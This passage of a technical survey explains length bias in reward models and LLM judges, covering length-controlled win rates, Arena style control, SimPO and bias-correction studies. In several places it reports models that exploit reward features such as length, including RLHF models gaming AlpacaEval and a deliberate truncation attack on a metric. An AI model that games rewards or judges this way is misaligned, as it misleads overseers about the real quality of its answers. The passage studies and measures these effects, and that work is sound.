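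When a penalty reduces the reward for one superficial feature of an answer, training exploits another that still raises it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. BLEU's brevity penalty had a similar limitation, since a system could avoid it by adding wrong words.

Researchers are still studying length penalties, and some seem to lower judged quality only slightly. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares three ways of controlling length during reinforcement learning with an uncontrolled version. The uncontrolled version wrote much longer answers, but two LLM judges scored the paper's own method, QGLAS, close to it. Both judges ranked the four methods in the same order.

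### Regression on length

Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often labelers would prefer a model's summaries if they were as long as the references. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to chatbots, estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

They modeled the judge's preference between an answer from model m and one from the baseline b as:

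log odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh((lenₘ − len_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The θ terms measure the two models' general strength. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φₘ measures how much extra length helps model m. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. In the last term, γₓ measures how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect the models differently.

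After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the probability of winning. The average over all prompts is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose that θₘ − θ_b is 0.2, φₘ is 1, and the prompt's difficulty makes no difference. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) adds 0.76 to the log odds, and the predicted chance of winning is 72%. A second standard deviation raises the chance only to 76%. Setting the length term to zero leaves only the 0.2, which gives a 55% chance.

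Stiennon and colleagues' regression used one length coefficient for all systems, while Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length coefficient, φₘ, for each model. They explain their method in terms of causal inference and don't cite Stiennon and colleagues, so they probably arrived at it independently.

#### Verbosity prompts and human rankings

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted each model to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A metric that depends on length would give very different scores under the two prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and one of the models tested.

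| Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction nearly eliminated the effect of the prompts on Mixtral's win rate. For Claude 2.1, the difference in win rate between concise and verbose answers fell only from 15 points to 12. Across the tested models, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from about 25% of the average win rate to 10%. Some variation should remain, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

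The corrected scores also agreed better with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users submit a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Over 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.07). The higher correlation suggests that the LLM judge had favored length more than the voters did. It can't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because the voters may have a length bias too.

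The ranking of models changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The largest falls were among open-source models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with those models having exploited AlpacaEval's preference for long answers.

#### Style control on Chatbot Arena

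Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for its human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, cite Dubois and colleagues as a recent use of the technique. The Arena already used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. Li and colleagues added a length term:

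(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. Similar terms covered headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

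Of the older remedies, evaluators have adopted this one most widely. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the Arena's correction to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval. The 2026 comparison of length penalties used the length correction built into Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an LLM judge.

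Correcting scores for length can change which method ranks first. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a competing method had a higher raw win rate than the paper's own method, but the paper's method had the highest length-controlled win rate.

### Does regression also remove quality?

Like Stiennon and colleagues' regression, these corrections can remove an advantage that a longer answer deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Because the chatbots determined the length of their own answers, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Li and colleagues hoped to do so with randomized trials.

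Dubois and colleagues reply that the regression only estimates how the judge would choose between answers of equal length. They list as a limitation the assumption that people want this comparison. They also restrained the length coefficient during fitting, so that the regression attributes to length only the part of a difference that the model's strength doesn't explain. This reduces but can't eliminate the risk of removing quality.

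This is a reasonable defense of reporting the corrected score beside the raw one, but it doesn't justify calling the difference between them length bias. The raw win rate may be more useful to a reader who wants thorough answers, and the corrected one to a reader choosing a model to use under a word limit.

The opposite criticism is that the regression removes too little. The researchers at Meta and New York University gave one Llama-3 model stricter or looser word limits on AlpacaEval prompts, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. They concluded that a developer could still manipulate the score through length. But the strictest limits were a tenth of the usual length, and answers that short were probably worse, so part of the variation may reflect quality.

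### Is there a descendant of the random-sentence baseline?

Sun and colleagues divided a summarizer's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same length. Dubois and colleagues tested a similar-looking correction that divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The corrected score's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96 and its variation across verbosity prompts was 15%, both somewhat worse than the regression's. The corrected score also isn't a win rate, because the percentages from comparing two models in opposite order no longer add up to 100.

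The resemblance is superficial. Sun and colleagues divided by the measured score of a system that picked sentences at random, while the AlpacaEval test divided by a mathematical function chosen because it worked well. Dubois and colleagues don't cite the summarization study. Its method would also be hard to copy for chatbots, because most prompts come without a source text that could supply random sentences on the right topic.

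Singhal and colleagues came closer to the original idea by training a model on length alone. Its reward was:

R* = 1 − |c/L − 1|

L is a target length, and the reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred each model's answers to those of the pre-RLHF model. "Longest of eight" means that the pre-RLHF model wrote eight answers and the researchers picked the longest.

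| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward with no information about content did about as well as a learned reward model. Like random sentences, it shows how much a system can score without skill at the task. But training on length apparently changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the judges preferred the length-trained model's answers, which averaged 118 tokens, to the longest of eight, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspected that a penalty for moving too far from the original model had prevented repetition and led the model to write more descriptive answers. Subtracting the length-trained model's win rate would therefore remove some real improvement along with the length effect.

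### Length normalization and SimPO

Translation systems divided the log probability of each translation by its word count, so that beam search wouldn't favor short ones. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the same average as a reward for training on preference pairs:

reward = (β / |y|) × Σ log P(yᵢ | earlier tokens, prompt)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and β sets the scale of the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other answer's by a set margin. DPO's reward instead depends on how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the original model.

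Adding up log probabilities without dividing by length leads to short output in beam search but long output in preference training. Suppose people prefer a 10-word answer with a total log probability of −5.0 to a 5-word answer with a total of −3.0. The preferred answer's total is 2.0 lower, so training has to raise its probability a great deal before it scores higher. After many such pairs, the model assigns too much probability to long text. When the totals are divided by length, the preferred answer already scores higher (−0.5 versus −0.6) and needs only a small adjustment.

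Meng and colleagues removed the division by length to see how much it mattered. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for two versions of the Mistral 7B model. The last column is the correlation between an answer's length and the average log probability the trained model assigns to its tokens.

| Training method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
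| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 0.34 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0.82 |

Without length normalization, SimPO produced long, repetitive answers and did worse than DPO. The correlations measure how each model's ratings vary with text length, not how much it writes. DPO had the higher correlation, but its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

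The size of SimPO's advantage over DPO also depends on the score used. On Mistral-Instruct, the advantage was 9.9 points in raw win rate but 5.3 after the length correction. On the instruction-trained Llama-3 model, the correction increased it from 2.6 points to 4.4. SimPO scored higher than DPO on both measures, but length probably contributed to its advantage on Mistral-Instruct.

Meng and colleagues connect SimPO to the older remedy by noting that average log probability is commonly used to rank options in beam search, and they cite earlier work on text generation that used it. Translation developers applied the remedy during the search, without changing the model, whereas SimPO applies it during training and so changes the model itself. Researchers still study the method, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same length-normalized formula.

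### Straw-man systems and length-altered tests

Chiang and colleagues suggested validating metrics on data that included deliberately bad systems with very short or very long output. Dubois and colleagues did something similar without citing them. Besides using the verbosity prompts, they tried to cheat their own metric with a truncation attack, which kept GPT-4's answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters.

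The raw win rate for this useless system was 3.7%, and a regression without safeguards raised it to 25.9%. Short answers almost always lose in the altered data, so the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts that they would win at equal length. Restraining the length coefficient lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

Another correction did far worse, letting the attack raise a model's score by 40.8 points. It averaged the model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones, so a few good answers in one group could count as much as hundreds of bad ones in the other. The sentence deletions that BLEU failed to penalize worked similarly, removing difficult material so that the rest determined the result.

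Recent tests of LLM judges alter or select individual answers instead of adding whole systems. The benchmark in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes some pairs with a short correct answer and a long, convincing but wrong explanation, and others with a long correct explanation and a short wrong one. With only the first kind, a judge that always preferred short answers would get a perfect score.

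*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple formula for the result of such a test:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A positive number means the judge favors longer answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' edit test, this difference was 23 points for the larger reward model and 12 for people. Part of a nonzero result may therefore reflect a difference in quality between the longer and shorter answers, and a human comparison helps estimate that part.

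The same 2026 paper shows that a judge can look accurate when a test has few examples that expose its bias. When judging answers to questions about images, the paper's judges tended to choose the more informative answer even if the image contradicted it. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges must therefore have usually chosen wrongly when the more informative answer was wrong.

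### Where the analogy fails

BLEU and ROUGE compare a candidate with a reference, whose length can serve as a target. Most reward models and LLM judges have no reference, so a length correction needs another standard. Singhal and colleagues chose a maximum length, and SERL uses the length of the competing answer. AlpacaEval's regression uses the baseline's length, but only to adjust for the difference in length between the two answers. It doesn't treat the baseline's length as ideal. Sun and colleagues objected to reference-based penalties because they treat the reference's length that way. Another standard is a limit stated in the prompt, which is the only one of these that can come from the person who will read the answer.

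The length effect of a formula such as F1 is also easier to predict than that of a reward model, because it follows from the formula's definition. Developers of a reward model have to measure how its scores change with length, and the result may not apply to other texts.

They also can't predict the effect from the training data alone. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. The table shows the correlation between reward and length, then the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences.

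| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72; 61.5% | 0.55; 70.0% | 0.67; 80.0% |
| Balanced for length | −0.13; 52.6% | −0.09; 61.9% | 0.62; 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing the data removed the correlation with length but left a reward model that was barely better than guessing. On the conversations, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs and made their most confident predictions on pairs where choosing the longer answer seemed to work. Balancing worked better on Stack Exchange. A model trained with the resulting reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF (148 tokens, down from 203), and judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time.

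Corrections to a finished reward model are hard to evaluate for a similar reason. Many of them estimate how strongly the reward depends on length and subtract that amount:

corrected reward = R − g × length

Developers estimate g from a fixed set of answers. Fein and colleagues applied a similar correction to reward models already trained to avoid length bias. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one model and hardly changed in another. A higher correlation isn't necessarily worse, because the earlier training may have gone too far and penalized long answers that deserved their scores.

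A correction can also look perfect on a fixed set of answers and fail later. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the correction uses the best linear estimate of the length effect on those answers, the corrected reward has no remaining linear dependence on length there. But training then changes what the model writes, and the dependence can return in the new answers or shift to another feature. They proved that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or lowered quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

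Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two models against the corrected reward, then measuring how the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the models' outputs change. None of the 30 published papers they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked.
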